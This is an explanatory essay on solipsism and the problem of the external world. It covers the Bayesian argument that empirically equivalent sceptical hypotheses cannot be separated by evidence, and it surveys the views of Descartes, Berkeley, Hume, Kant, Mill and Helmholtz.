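# Solipsism, the external world and the limits of empirical evidence

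## Why some hypotheses fit every possible observation

The problem of the external world is whether anyone can know, or even have good reason to believe, that anything exists beyond their own mind. The external world is whatever exists independently of one's own conscious experience, including tables, planets and other people's minds. Almost everyone accepts external-world realism, the view that such a world exists and is roughly as it appears.

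People learn about the world through experience, but we can describe situations in which the experience stays the same while the world behind it is very different, or absent. In the best-known modern example, the brain in a vat, someone keeps a brain alive in a tank and feeds it artificial signals that give it the experiences of an ordinary life. On the simulation hypothesis, we and our surroundings are part of a computer simulation. Philosophers call these sceptical hypotheses. If one were true, our experience would be as it is, but most of our beliefs about the world would be false or unsupported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* gives an example of a belief that is true but unsupported, building on the evil demon that René Descartes imagined in 1641. The demon makes a bodiless mind seem to see its own hands while dangling a pair of real, unattached hands in front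 of it. The victim truly believes that there are hands nearby, but does not know it.

A sceptic about the external world holds that we should suspend judgement about what lies outside our minds, because we cannot rule out hypotheses such as that we are brains in vats. The sceptic need not believe that anyone really is a brain in a vat.

### What "solipsism" means

The most sweeping sceptical hypothesis is solipsism. Bertrand Russell gave the usual definition in *Human Knowledge* (1948), the belief that I alone exist. He pointed out that unless solipsism is true, it is not a single doctrine, because "I alone exist" is a different claim for each person who considers it. Schwitzgebel and Moore's *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* uses a stricter version, radical solipsism. On this view, one's own stream of conscious experience is the only thing in the universe, so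 there are no material objects, no other minds, and not even an unconscious part of one's own mind.

This is a claim about what exists, and philosophers call it metaphysical solipsism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* points out that the sole survivor of a nuclear war might correctly believe that no other mind exists and still not be a solipsist. Metaphysical solipsism would be false in that case, because the ruins would still exist when the survivor looked away.

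Epistemological solipsism, in its general form, holds that I can know only my own mind, and it leaves open what else exists. Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, uses the term for the narrower thesis that I do not know that other minds exist. Helton's example is a "lonely being" with a normal body on a normal planet, surrounded by billions of mindless holograms that seem to every sense to be people. Someone could admit that they cannot rule out this scenario and still think that other people very probably have minds.

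The claim that nothing exists beyond one's data is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody knows of anything beyond them, and Russell confused the two in print. He liked to say that the logician Christine Ladd-Franklin had written to him that she was a solipsist and was surprised that there were no others. Trybus went back to the letters in *Two of a Kind* and found that her position was more careful. In August 1912 Ladd-Franklin told Russell that the solipsist must say only "so much is true" and must not add "no more is true". In the same letter she called herself a "Hypothetical Realist", because she accepted physical objects as a good hypothesis that nobody had proved. Russell answered in September that he was inclined to agree with all of it. By 1948 he was making much the same distinction himself, calling the first claim dogmatic solipsism and the second sceptical solipsism. He added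 that a consistent sceptical solipsist has to give up their own past and future as well as tables and neighbours, unless they trust some inference that goes beyond the data. Without one, they are left with only the experience of the present moment.

Solipsism can also serve as a method. An inquirer starts from their own experience alone to find out how much they can rebuild from it, and need not believe either of the claims above. Descartes's doubt was an exercise of this kind. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, recalled an early wish to "establish physics upon a solipsistic basis", a project he later gave up. Schwitzgebel and Moore use only premises that a solipsist could accept, so their paper refers to a "seeming" spreadsheet and a "seeming" collaborator.

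Solipsism's metaphysical claim competes with realism as an account of what exists, so one would hope that evidence could decide between them.

### Why an observation cannot separate them

Someone who suspects that they are a brain in a vat might pinch their arm. If the arm is real, it hurts. If the arm is an illusion, a good enough computer picks up the signals meant for the fingers and sends back the same pain. Feeling nothing wouldn't settle the question either, because real arms sometimes go numb, and a computer that copies real arms will sometimes copy a numb one. Whether or not the pinch hurts, the person had the same reason to expect that result on both hypotheses. Huemer (2016) observes in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* that the scientists running the computer could produce any apparent result of any test, so more elaborate tests don't help.

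Probability theory makes the point exact. Call the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence comes in its prior, and its probability afterwards its posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem connects the three:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". Now let W be external-world realism and V the vat hypothesis. Write the theorem out once for each and divide the first line by the second. The term P(E), which is usually the hardest to estimate, cancels, and what remains is the odds form of the theorem:

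P(W | E) / P(V | E) = [P(E | W) / P(E | V)] × [P(W) / P(V)]

The relative odds of two hypotheses after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. Two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if their likelihoods differ for some possible outcome.

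Two hypotheses are empirically equivalent when they give every possible course of experience the same probability. Their likelihood ratio is then 1 whatever is observed, so their relative odds stay the same. Collecting more observations does not help, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, and any product of ones is 1.

Anyone can construct an equivalent rival to realism by copying its probabilities. The rival hypothesis is that only my stream of experience exists, and that each course it might follow has the same probability as it has under realism. The likelihoods then match by construction, without any discovery about minds or worlds. The same method works with a vat, a dream or a simulation in place of the solitary stream.

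In ordinary science a doubtful reading calls for a second instrument or a second observer. If one thermometer in ten is faulty, and the faults are independent, two thermometers will both be faulty only once in a hundred times, so their agreement counts for a good deal. This works because the instruments can go wrong separately. On the vat hypothesis they cannot, because a single computer produces both readings. It also produces the colleague who leans over and confirms them. Each new check reaches the person as a further stretch of experience, the sight of a number or the sound of a voice, and the equivalent hypothesis already covers that stretch with the same probability as realism does. (Some philosophers object that evidence is more than experience, and that someone who sees a table has the table itself to go on.)

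### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose someone gives ordinary reality a probability of 0.98 and each of two kinds of simulation a probability of 0.01. For simplicity, ordinary reality never produces glitches. The first kind of simulation has a 50% chance of a visible glitch each year, independently of other years. The second is flawless, and the experiences in it are exactly as probable as they would be in ordinary reality. Ten years pass and nobody sees a glitch.

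| Hypothesis | Probability at the start | Likelihood of ten years without a glitch | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reality | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98989 |
| Simulation with glitches | 0.01 | 1/1,024 | 0.00001 |
| Flawless simulation | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01010 |

The second likelihood is one half to the tenth power. The last column is each starting probability multiplied by its likelihood, with the three results rescaled to add up to 1. The odds of the glitchy simulation against ordinary reality have fallen by a factor of 1,024, from 1:98 to 1:100,352. The odds of the flawless simulation against ordinary reality are still 1:98.

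The probability of the flawless simulation has risen slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0101, because the probability lost by the glitchy simulation went to the flawless one and to ordinary reality. The combined probability of the two simulations has fallen from 2% to about 1%, so ten quiet years are evidence against the general idea that we live in a simulation. But another thousand quiet years would leave the total at about 1%, because almost all of what remains belongs to the flawless version.

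Experience can change the starting odds for the glitchy simulation but not for the flawless one. Suppose a person begins by thinking the glitchy simulation a thousand times more probable than ordinary reality. Thirty years without a glitch halve those odds thirty times, dividing them by more than a billion, so the person should then think ordinary reality about a million times more probable. With enough evidence of this kind, people who began with very different odds end up close together. A person who begins by thinking the flawless simulation a thousand times more probable than ordinary reality will always think so if experience is the only evidence.

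### Testable versions and equivalent ones

Whether evidence bears on a sceptical hypothesis depends on which version of it is meant. Some versions of "We live in a simulation" are testable because they make certain experiences more or less likely than realism does, while others are empirically equivalent to realism, so no observation can favour one over the other. The same is true of the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis and solipsism.

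A hypothesis can be compatible with every possible observation without being empirically equivalent to its rivals, because it may give those observations different probabilities. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, while a two-headed coin is certain to do so. Ten heads in a row are therefore strong evidence against the fair coin, though they don't rule it out. Huemer applies this distinction to the brain in a vat. On what he calls the broad hypothesis, I am a brain in a vat, and scientists stimulate me so that I have experiences of some kind. This is compatible with an ordinary life, but also with meaningless noise or unbroken pleasure, so it gives little reason to expect the orderly experience that people have. On the narrow hypothesis, the scientists give the brain experiences like those of a normal human being. This makes orderly experience more likely,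 but Huemer argues that the added detail lowers the hypothesis's prior probability.

Schwitzgebel and Moore make a similar division within solipsism. One could define solipsism in advance so that its predictions never conflict with those of realism. It would then either predict nothing or simply copy realism's predictions, which they consider a defect by ordinary scientific standards. They prefer to work with a version whose predictions could turn out to be false. This is a fair criticism of the insulated version as a research tool, but a hypothesis can be useless for research and still be true.

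Any test of solipsism or of the simulation hypothesis tests one version of it, and a defender can always respond to a bad result by switching to another version. Switching is legitimate, but the new version doesn't gain the probability that the old one lost. In the example, a believer in the glitchy simulation might switch to the flawless one after ten years, but the probability of the flawless simulation has only risen from 0.01 to 0.0101.

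Finding a glitch would also settle only part of the question. Suppose that hallucinations and faulty screens produce a convincing imitation of a glitch once in a million years. If a glitch appeared in the first year, the odds would shift from 98 to 1 in favour of ordinary reality over the glitchy simulation to about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the glitchy simulation. But the odds in favour of ordinary reality over the flawless simulation would still be 98 to 1.

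### Refuted, improbable, uncertain

Evidence refutes a hypothesis when it has zero probability under that hypothesis, because the hypothesis's posterior probability is then zero too. Evidence disconfirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis less probable. In the example, the evidence strongly disconfirms the glitchy simulation but does not refute it, because such a simulation could by chance run for ten years without a glitch. Evidence can neither refute an empirically equivalent rival to realism nor shift the odds between the two.

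Fitting every possible observation does not make a hypothesis probable. For example, a brain in a vat could have the experiences of an ordinary life whether the vat is run by one scientist, two, or any number up to a thousand. These thousand hypotheses all fit every possible observation, but at most one of them can be true. Their probabilities therefore add up to no more than 1, and at least one hypothesis has a probability of a thousandth or less. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines having all his present experiences, of typing quietly in a café, while he is in fact Napoleon directing troops on a battlefield. This scenario is compatible with all his evidence, but he thinks it deserves negligible credence. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) is more generous to the sceptic and defends a credence of about 1% in all radically sceptical scenarios combined, which leaves about 99% for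 realism.

The sceptic can reply to such figures by arguing for neutrality rather than for the vat, as Schupbach (2018) explains in a review of Tomoji Shogenji's *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*. The neutral statement "either ordinary reality or the vat" is always more probable than "ordinary reality" alone, so long as the vat has any probability. If the vat is the flawless simulation in the example above, the neutral statement has a probability of 99.999% and the definite one 98.989%. But an "either–or" statement is safer than a definite one on every subject. "Measles, or something that looks exactly like measles" is a safer diagnosis than "measles", yet doctors are not unreasonable to diagnose measles.

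The neutral statement's small advantage does show that belief in the external world falls short of certainty. Huemer accepts this, granting that the vat hypothesis has a probability above zero. He sets aside sceptics who conclude from this alone that nobody knows anything about the world, because they are setting a standard for the word "know". He responds to the sceptic who makes the more disturbing claim that we have no good reason to prefer realism to the vat hypothesis, so our ordinary beliefs are not even justified. This sceptic needs two premises, that experience provides no evidence against the vat hypothesis and that nothing apart from experience provides a reason to prefer realism. The equal-likelihood argument establishes the first premise for the equivalent versions of the hypothesis. It does not address the second, because it takes the prior odds as given, and philosophers disagree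 about where those odds come from.

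## From the dream argument to Kant's proof, before 1641 to 1787

If experience cannot change the odds between realism and a rival that fits experience equally well, any reason to prefer realism must come from elsewhere. René Descartes looked for one in God's honesty, and Immanuel Kant in the conditions that make ordered experience possible. Between the two, George Berkeley thought we could do without matter, and David Hume thought no argument for matter could succeed.

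Doubts about the senses are much older. Sextus Empiricus, who lived around AD 200, collected the arguments of the Pyrrhonian sceptics, Greek philosophers who suspended judgement about how things really are. Some start from the fact that things seem different to people who are awake or asleep, healthy or ill. Honey tastes sweet to most people and bitter to someone with jaundice, and Sextus asked which taste was the honey's own, but not whether the honey existed. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, described a more drastic doubt in his autobiography. A star looks the size of a coin, yet astronomers prove that it is larger than the earth. Since reason can show that the senses are wrong, he wondered whether something else might show that reason is wrong too. He argued that we firmly believe in our dreams until we wake, so there could be a further state from which waking life would look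 like a dream. He wrote that the doubt lasted about two months, and that God ended it by casting a light into his heart rather than through a proof.

### Doubting everything at once

Descartes, in his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), asked whether he knew anything at all about the world outside his mind, while leaving his knowledge of his own thoughts in place. Nobody could finish checking their beliefs one at a time, so he looked for a single case that could stand for the rest. A square tower may look round from far away, but that only shows that we should be careful about distant towers. Stroud (1984), in *The Problem of the External World*, explains that Descartes therefore picked about the best position anyone can be in. He is at home beside a warm fire, wearing a dressing gown and holding a sheet of paper. The dream argument, in a form close to Stroud's reconstruction, then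 runs as follows:

1. If the senses give anyone knowledge of the world, they give Descartes the knowledge that he is sitting by the fire.
2. He could have exactly these experiences while lying in bed and dreaming.
3. If he were dreaming that he was sitting by the fire, he would not know that he was.
4. So he knows that he is sitting by the fire only if he knows that he is not dreaming.
5. He cannot know that he is not dreaming.
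6. So he does not know that he is sitting by the fire, and the senses give nobody knowledge of the world.

Descartes mentions that he has often had such dreams, which seems to assume some knowledge of beds and nights. Stroud replies that the argument needs only the possibility of dreaming, and would trouble someone who had never dreamt before. The third step holds even when the dream happens to be accurate, because the dream is then true only by luck. Stroud retells a story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was giving a speech in the House of Lords and woke up to find himself giving one.

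The fourth step does not follow from the third. The third is about dreamers, while the fourth says that even people who are awake know nothing unless they also know that they are awake. To connect the two, we need something like the principle that people who know something must be able to rule out whatever they recognise as incompatible with their knowing it. We do often reason this way. If I say that there is a goldfinch in the garden because the bird is yellow, but for all I can tell it is a canary, I don't know that it is a goldfinch. A juror who cannot exclude the possibility that the witnesses invented an alibi doesn't know that the suspect was in Cleveland, even if he was. Stroud doubts that we apply any such principle without limit in daily life, but he thinks the sceptic is right if it is part of our ordinary idea of knowledge.

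Stroud argues that attacking the fifth step is hopeless for anyone who has accepted the fourth. Most people would rather attack the fifth, since they think there must be some way to tell whether they are awake. Suppose there is a test that only a waking person can pass. Descartes would first have to learn that the test works. That is a fact about the world, so he could learn it only when he already knew he was awake. Even if he somehow knew that the test works, he would also have to know that he had really passed it and not just dreamed that he had. A second test might show that he did not dream the first, but he could dream the second as well, and so on without end.

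This regress defeats any attempt to meet the condition in the fourth step, but a test can still provide evidence that one is awake. If dreamers seldom seem to themselves to pass it, then seeming to pass it makes it more probable that one is awake, though one would need some reason to believe that this is rare among dreamers.

Dreams also leave some beliefs standing. The chapter on Descartes in *Central Works of Philosophy* asks whether the dream argument reaches beyond specific beliefs, such as that I am sitting down, to the general belief that I have some sort of body among other bodies. Descartes himself compared dreams to paintings of imaginary creatures, whose makers still take the colours from life. He added that two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. To put even these beliefs in doubt he imagined a demon of the greatest power and cunning:

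1. A powerful enough deceiver could give me every experience I have although there were no earth, no sky and no bodies, and could make me go wrong whenever I added two and three.
2. Nothing that I have established so far rules out such a deceiver.
3. I should withhold assent from whatever is not completely certain.
4. So I should withhold assent from the belief in bodies, and for the time being from simple arithmetic.

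The third premise is very strict. Descartes adopted it because he wanted to rebuild the sciences on unshakable foundations, but he granted in the same Meditation that his ordinary opinions were highly probable and more reasonable to believe than to deny. The demon argument therefore makes the belief in bodies uncertain but leaves open how probable it is.

### Descartes's way back

Even a demon cannot deceive someone who does not exist, so Descartes could be certain that he existed as long as he was thinking. This is the cogito, from the Latin for "I think". It gave him one mind and no world. He tried to recover the world in the later Meditations, and the argument, with many details left out, is this:

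1. I exist, and I have an idea of an infinitely perfect being.
2. The cause of an idea must have at least as much reality, or perfection, as the idea represents its object as having.
3. I am imperfect, so I cannot have caused this idea. Only an infinitely perfect being could have, so God exists.
4. Deceiving people is an imperfection, so God is no deceiver.
5. My sensory experiences come to me whether I want them or not. I have a very strong inclination to believe that bodies cause them, and God has given me no means of finding out otherwise.
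6. If bodies did not cause them, God would be a deceiver. So bodies exist.

The argument fails at the second premise. A person might form the idea of an infinite being by thinking of a finite one and removing the limits, as Pierre Gassendi objected at the time, and then the idea needs no infinite cause. Descartes accepted the premise because it seemed evident to him. But he had just supposed a demon who could mislead him about the sum of two and three, and such a demon could also make a false principle about causes seem evident. If Descartes answers that God guarantees whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly, he relies on God to support a premise in the proof of God. Antoine Arnauld pointed out this circle in objections that Descartes printed with the book. Descartes replied that he needed God's guarantee only for conclusions he remembered having proved, not for what he was clearly perceiving.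 This partly answers Arnauld, but the proof of the external world then depends on the second premise seeming obvious, and many careful readers have not found it so.

Hume generalized the difficulty in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of his first *Enquiry* (1748). He argued that whatever certain principle we start from, we can move beyond it only by using the faculties we have agreed to doubt, so Descartes's doubt would be incurable if anyone could reach it. Hume also attacked the appeal to God's honesty. If God's honesty guaranteed our senses, they would never mislead us, but they plainly do. Descartes has a fair answer to this second point, because we can correct a mistake about a distant tower but not one about whether there are any bodies.

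Once he had God's guarantee, Descartes also offered a test for dreaming. Memory connects waking experiences with one another and with the rest of one's life, but it does not connect dreams in this way. Thomas Hobbes asked whether someone could dream that the connections were there. Descartes conceded that a dreamer could, but said the dreamer would not really be making them. That is true, but it does not help a person tell whether they are making the connections or only dreaming that they are.

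### Minds without matter

Descartes had argued that something other than himself must cause his sensory experiences, and had relied on God to show that this cause was matter. Berkeley, an Irish clergyman, kept God but denied that matter exists. His argument, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) and *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), begins with what we perceive. A table, as we know it, is a certain colour, shape and hardness. Berkeley held that these are ideas, meaning contents of a mind, and that an idea cannot exist without a mind that has it. He concluded that a table's existence consists in its being perceived.

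Berkeley also argued that experience could never reveal matter existing apart from all perception. Suppose a mind received the same sensations that we do, in the same order, without any bodies to cause them. It would have every reason we have to believe in bodies. This is an early statement of the idea that two hypotheses can be empirically equivalent, and it supports the equal-likelihood argument. Berkeley used it against matter. He did not think it threatened our knowledge of tables, because on his view we perceive the table itself and nothing is hidden behind it.

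Berkeley believed in many minds besides his own, so he was not a solipsist. He could not choose what he saw when he opened his eyes, and he concluded that another will produced these ideas in him. He took their order and steadiness as signs that the will was God's. He inferred other human minds from the speech and movements of the bodies he perceived. He held that God's perceptions keep a tree in existence when no human is looking at it. God and other people do not depend on Berkeley's experience, so in the sense used here he accepted an external world and denied only that it contained matter.

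He could still tell real things from imaginary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Arguments* (2009) cites his remark that the ideas of real things are more regular, vivid and constant. On his account, a person who sees an oar in the water as bent perceives correctly what is before them and goes wrong only in what they infer, for instance that the oar would also feel bent.

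Berkeley's argument is weakest where it moves from "I did not choose this experience" to "another mind produced it". People don't choose their nightmares either, yet nightmares seem to need no second mind. Berkeley has to assume that his own mind cannot produce ideas without his noticing. A radical solipsist would deny that the experiences have any cause.

### Why we believe in lasting objects

In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that we must take the existence of bodies for granted in all our reasoning and can only ask what causes us to believe in it.

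Hume wanted to explain why we believe that things go on existing while nobody perceives them, and so exist independently of our minds. He argued that the senses cannot produce this belief, because nobody can perceive a thing while it is unperceived. Philosophical arguments cannot produce it either, because children have the belief and have never heard any. Hume concluded that the imagination produces it, and asked which features of experience lead it to do so. He rejected involuntariness, the feature that had impressed Berkeley, because pain is as involuntary as any sensation and more forceful than most, and yet we take the warmth to be in the fire and the pain of a burn to be only in ourselves.

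Hume's answer was constancy and coherence. Constancy means that experiences come back unchanged. When he shuts his eyes and opens them again, the bed, the table and the books look the same. Coherence means that experiences change in a regular way. When he returns to his room after an hour, the fire has burnt lower, as other fires have done while he watched them.

Hume's main example of coherence is a porter's visit. Sitting with his face to the fire, he hears a noise like a door turning on its hinges, and a moment later a porter comes towards him with a letter. In the past, that noise has accompanied the sight of a moving door. Unless the door behind him still exists, the noise has now occurred without one. The porter is too heavy to rise through the air to the room, so the stairs must still exist. The letter is from a friend two hundred leagues away, which makes sense only if the sea, the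 ferries and the post have all existed in the meantime.

Hume thought that this inference went further than ordinary reasoning from experience, though it looks similar. He had often heard the noise while facing the other way, so in his experience the noise and the sight of the door went together only some of the time. When he supposed that the door moved every time, he credited objects with more regularity than he had found in his perceptions. Habit alone could not explain this, because a habit cannot exceed the regularity that formed it. Hume attributed it to the imagination, which keeps going once it is moving in one direction, like a galley after the rowers have stopped.

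Hume considered this too weak to support the whole belief and relied more on constancy. The view of the room after a blink is so like the view before it that the mind passes from one to the other as easily as if it had never stopped looking, and takes the two for a single thing. But the blink interrupted the view, and a thing that had stopped existing and started again would not be a single thing. We resolve this conflict by supposing that the thing existed throughout. The remembered views give the supposition some of their liveliness, and for Hume a belief is a lively idea.

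Hume did not think this process gives us any reason to hold the belief, and he thought a simple experiment counted against it. If you press one eye with a finger, everything you see doubles. We do not believe that both images keep existing independently, and the two are of the same kind, so what we see depends on our organs. Philosophers respond by distinguishing a fleeting perception from a lasting object that causes it. Hume objected that they would never have thought of the lasting object without first holding the everyday belief they were now rejecting.

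### The silence of experience

In the *Enquiry* Hume asked what could support the philosophers' version. He reasoned that whether external objects produce the perceptions that resemble them is a question of fact, and that we settle such questions by experience. We learn that one thing causes another by repeatedly finding the two together, as with smoke and fire. To learn that tables cause perceptions of tables, we would have to observe the tables separately from the perceptions. But the mind has only its perceptions, so on this question experience "is, and must be entirely silent". As far as we can learn from experience, the perceptions might come from the mind's own energy, some unknown spirit, or a cause even less known to us.

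Hume's argument is broader than the equal-likelihood argument. If Hume is right, we can never gather evidence about what lies behind our perceptions, whatever the rival hypotheses predict. His argument also depends on two assumptions that his critics reject.

Hume held that the mind never has anything before it except perceptions. He argued that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, while the real table stays the same size, so what we see must be an image. Thomas Reid answered in 1785 that the geometry of vision requires a real table of fixed size to look smaller from further away, so the change in appearance is what we should expect if we see the table itself. Reid's reply defeats Hume's example, but it does not show that we see tables, because a person in a perfect dream would find the same geometry there.

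The other assumption is that we can infer a cause only from effects that we have observed together with it. But scientists routinely infer things that nobody has observed because they would explain what we do observe. Hume's own example of the porter shows how much lasting objects would explain. If explaining a great deal counts in favour of a hypothesis, experience might bear on the question, and the argument would then be about whether realism explains our experience better than its rivals do.

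Hume expected his readers to go on believing in ordinary objects such as tables. "Nature is always too strong for principle," he wrote, and a sceptic who had to deal with ordinary life would soon be laughing at his own doubts. The *Treatise* likewise predicts that, an hour later, the reader will again be convinced that there is an external world.

### Kant's Refutation of Idealism

Kant thought it a scandal that philosophy had no proof of things outside us, a complaint G. E. Moore answered in 1939 by holding up his hands as proof. In 1787 Kant added the *Refutation of Idealism* to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, giving a one-paragraph proof followed by three notes. He took Berkeley to hold that objects in space are impossible and Descartes to hold only that they are doubtful, and he aimed the proof at Descartes. Descartes had assumed that we are directly aware of our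 inner experience and have to infer everything else. Kant tried to show that we could not have this inner experience without perceiving outer things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version by the philosopher Georges Dicker, which in slightly simpler words is:

1. I am aware that my experiences happened in a particular order in time.
2. I can be aware of this only if I perceive something lasting by which I can determine their order.
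3. None of my own conscious states can be this lasting thing.
4. Time itself cannot be it either.
5. If the second, third and fourth premises are true, I can be aware of the order only if I perceive lasting objects in space outside me.
6. So I perceive lasting objects in space outside me.

Suppose I remember a telephone call and a walk, and want to know which came first. The memories have no timestamps, but I recall that it was light during the call and dark during the walk, so I use the sun to work out that the call came first. According to the third premise, my own experiences could not have settled the order, because they come and go and their order is what I am trying to find out. The argument includes the fourth premise because nobody perceives time apart from the things that happen in it.

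The first premise assumes that memory is broadly reliable. A sceptic will reject it if they suggest that I came into existence five minutes ago, with false memories of calls and walks. Even if we accept the premise, the conclusion is limited. Kant accepted that any particular experience might be a dream or a delusion, though he thought dreams and delusions were possible only because imagination reworks earlier perceptions of real things. Chignell (2010), in *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, adds that an argument from the order of past experiences shows at most that there were outer objects in the past. If a demon took over in the middle of my life, it could deceive me completely about the present, and I could still use my old memories of the sun to put the events of my youth in order.

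The most damaging objection has been that apparent permanence might be enough. A lifelong brain in a vat seems to see the sun rise and set, and can order its memories by that apparent sun as well as we can order ours by the real one. One of Berkeley's minds could do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a purer case, in which one corner of a person's field of consciousness contains the image of a digital clock that corresponds to no external object. James van Cleve suggested that nothing even has to appear to last, because a momentary flash every second showing the date and time would be enough.

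Dicker replies that our experience contains no such clock, and that our inner states are too irregular to serve as one. Chignell grants that this may be true but calls it a mere fact about human psychology. The argument would fail for someone who had always heard a voice counting the seconds since their birth, or a tone slowly rising in pitch. Kant wanted a proof from necessary truths, so this is a serious problem for Dicker's reading of him. It matters less to the question of whether there is an external world, because a sceptic who grants that I know my own experience can hardly object when I report no clock in it. But Dicker's reply does not address the brain in the vat, which has an apparent sun and so needs no inner clock.

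A sentence that Kant rewrote in the preface to the second edition supports a better reply. He says that whatever I find in myself is a representation, and that representations change, so they require something lasting that is distinct from all of them. Each glimpse of the apparent sun is a passing experience. A series of glimpses can serve as a clock only if they are glimpses of one thing that moves steadily across the sky while I am not looking, so an apparent sun that existed only in the glimpses would not be enough.

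This explains why we cannot treat our experience as a mere string of sensations and still date our memories by the sun. But the brain in the vat also takes its glimpses to be of one lasting sun, and it dates its memories successfully, although there is no such sun. It needs only to believe in the sun. Barry Stroud made this criticism of arguments like Kant's in 1968. They claim that something must exist for us to think as we do, but Stroud objected that it would be enough for us to believe that it exists. Dicker's last version of the argument concludes only that I conceive of some of my experiences as caused by objects that I perceive. Chignell remarks that a sceptic hardly needs to resist that conclusion.

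Kant had a further answer to the suggestion that we only imagine outer things. He wrote in a footnote that to imagine something as outside us, we must already have an outer sense, and so be able to tell what we receive from what we make up. This argument is aimed at someone who thinks the mind invents all its outer experience. It has little force against the vat or the demon, where experience does come from outside the mind. A solipsist can also ask why an experience that seems received must have come from anything.

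How much Kant's proof establishes also depends on what he meant by "outside". He held that space is a form our minds give to experience, and that objects in space are appearances, not things in themselves. These objects depend less on any one person's perception than Berkeley's do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the actual oar for Kant is the one that fits the causal laws, so a person who sees it as bent is mistaken. But commentators disagree about whether such objects exist independently of experience. If they do not, even a sound proof of objects in space would not establish that there is an external world.

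Kim (2024), in *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, proposes a more modest reading, comparing Kant's refutations to debunking arguments, which undermine a belief by exposing a defect in its grounds. On this reading, the Refutation challenges Descartes's right to doubt everything outside himself while keeping an orderly history of his own experiences. We normally date those experiences by the sun, clocks and other people. A sceptic who suspends judgement about all of these has to find another way to date them or give up the orderly history.

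## How scientists came to treat the world's reality as a working assumption, 1865 to 2026

Nineteenth-century writers on the senses mostly stopped looking for a proof of the external world like Kant's. They asked what belief in that world adds to our expectations about experience, and whether science could do without the belief.

John Stuart Mill took up Hume's question of why we believe in an external world at all. In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of his 1865 book on the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton, he argued against Hamilton's view that we know by intuition that something exists outside us. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, explains that Mill thought such appeals to intuition did political harm, because people could call a prejudice an intuition and avoid giving reasons for it. Mill tried to show that people would come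 to believe in external objects even if they started with only sensations, an ability to expect more of them, and a tendency to associate things they had experienced together.

Mill imagines seeing a sheet of white paper on a table and then going into another room. The sensations have stopped, but he is sure that he could have had them again by going back at any moment since he left. These possibilities of sensation come in groups, so that someone who sees the paper also expects to be able to touch it. They also change in regular ways whether or not anyone is attending to them, as when the fire goes out while he sleeps or the corn ripens while he is away. Since the sensations come and go while the possibilities last, he comes to regard the possibilities as the real thing and the sensations as their effects.

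Mill therefore defined matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation", and said that he believed in matter in this sense, as did all Berkeley's followers. He believed that Calcutta would still exist if everyone in it died. When he examined this belief, he found only the thought that if he were transported to the banks of the Hooghly, he would have the sensations that make people say Calcutta is there.

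A solipsist could accept almost all of this, because a claim about what I would see in the next room is still a claim about my experience. Mill reached an external world only by adding that other people rely on the same possibilities. But he knew of other people through the sight and sound of their bodies, and on his theory those bodies were groups of sensations he might have, so he needed a separate reason to think they had minds. His definition also rules out the ordinary explanation of why I would see the paper if I went back, which is that the paper is on the table. If the paper's being there consists in the fact that I would see it, it cannot explain that fact.

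Ryan points out that neither Mill nor Hamilton separated psychology from the theory of knowledge as philosophers do now. Mill's account of how belief in an external world arises weakens Hamilton's claim that the belief must be an intuition, but it does not show whether the belief is true.

### Helmholtz on signs and dreams

In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture at the University of Berlin in 1878, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz approached the question through the study of nerves. His teacher Johannes Müller had found that each sensory nerve produces only its own kind of sensation, whatever excites it. The optic nerve produces a sensation of light whether light, an electric current or a blow to the eye excites it. One cause can also produce different sensations, since the radiation we see as light also warms the skin.

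Helmholtz concluded that sensations are signs of external things, not images of them. Unlike a portrait, a sign need not resemble what it stands for. It need only be the same whenever the same object acts on us in the same conditions. Different sensations therefore always have different causes, but more than one cause can produce the same sensation. For example, red light mixed with green-blue light looks white, and so does yellow light mixed with ultramarine light.

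Signs of this kind are enough for discovering laws. If a berry forms red pigment and sugar as it ripens, we will experience redness and sweetness together in such berries, although nothing in the berry resembles either sensation. We also have to learn to read the signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes his example of a grain of sand. Someone who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain under each thinks there are two grains. If they hold a single grain between the same two fingers, they may have the same sensations of touch, but they think there is only one because they know how their fingers are placed.

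Helmholtz thought that we test our interpretations of our sensations every time we move. By walking about or turning our heads, we learn which changes in our sensations we can produce and undo at will. He found these small experiments more convincing than passive observation because we know that our own decision to move began the chain of causes. But they are convincing only if the decision does not produce the new sensations by purely mental means, which is roughly what happens in a dream. The dreamer seems to climb into a boat, push off from the shore and see the surroundings shift, though there is no boat. Helmholtz thought that if everything in a dream obeyed the laws of nature, only the possibility of waking up would distinguish it from waking life.

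He therefore did not see how anyone could refute "even the most extreme subjective idealism", which treats life as a dream. He was willing to condemn the idea in the strongest terms as improbable and unsatisfactory, but he thought someone could develop it without contradiction.

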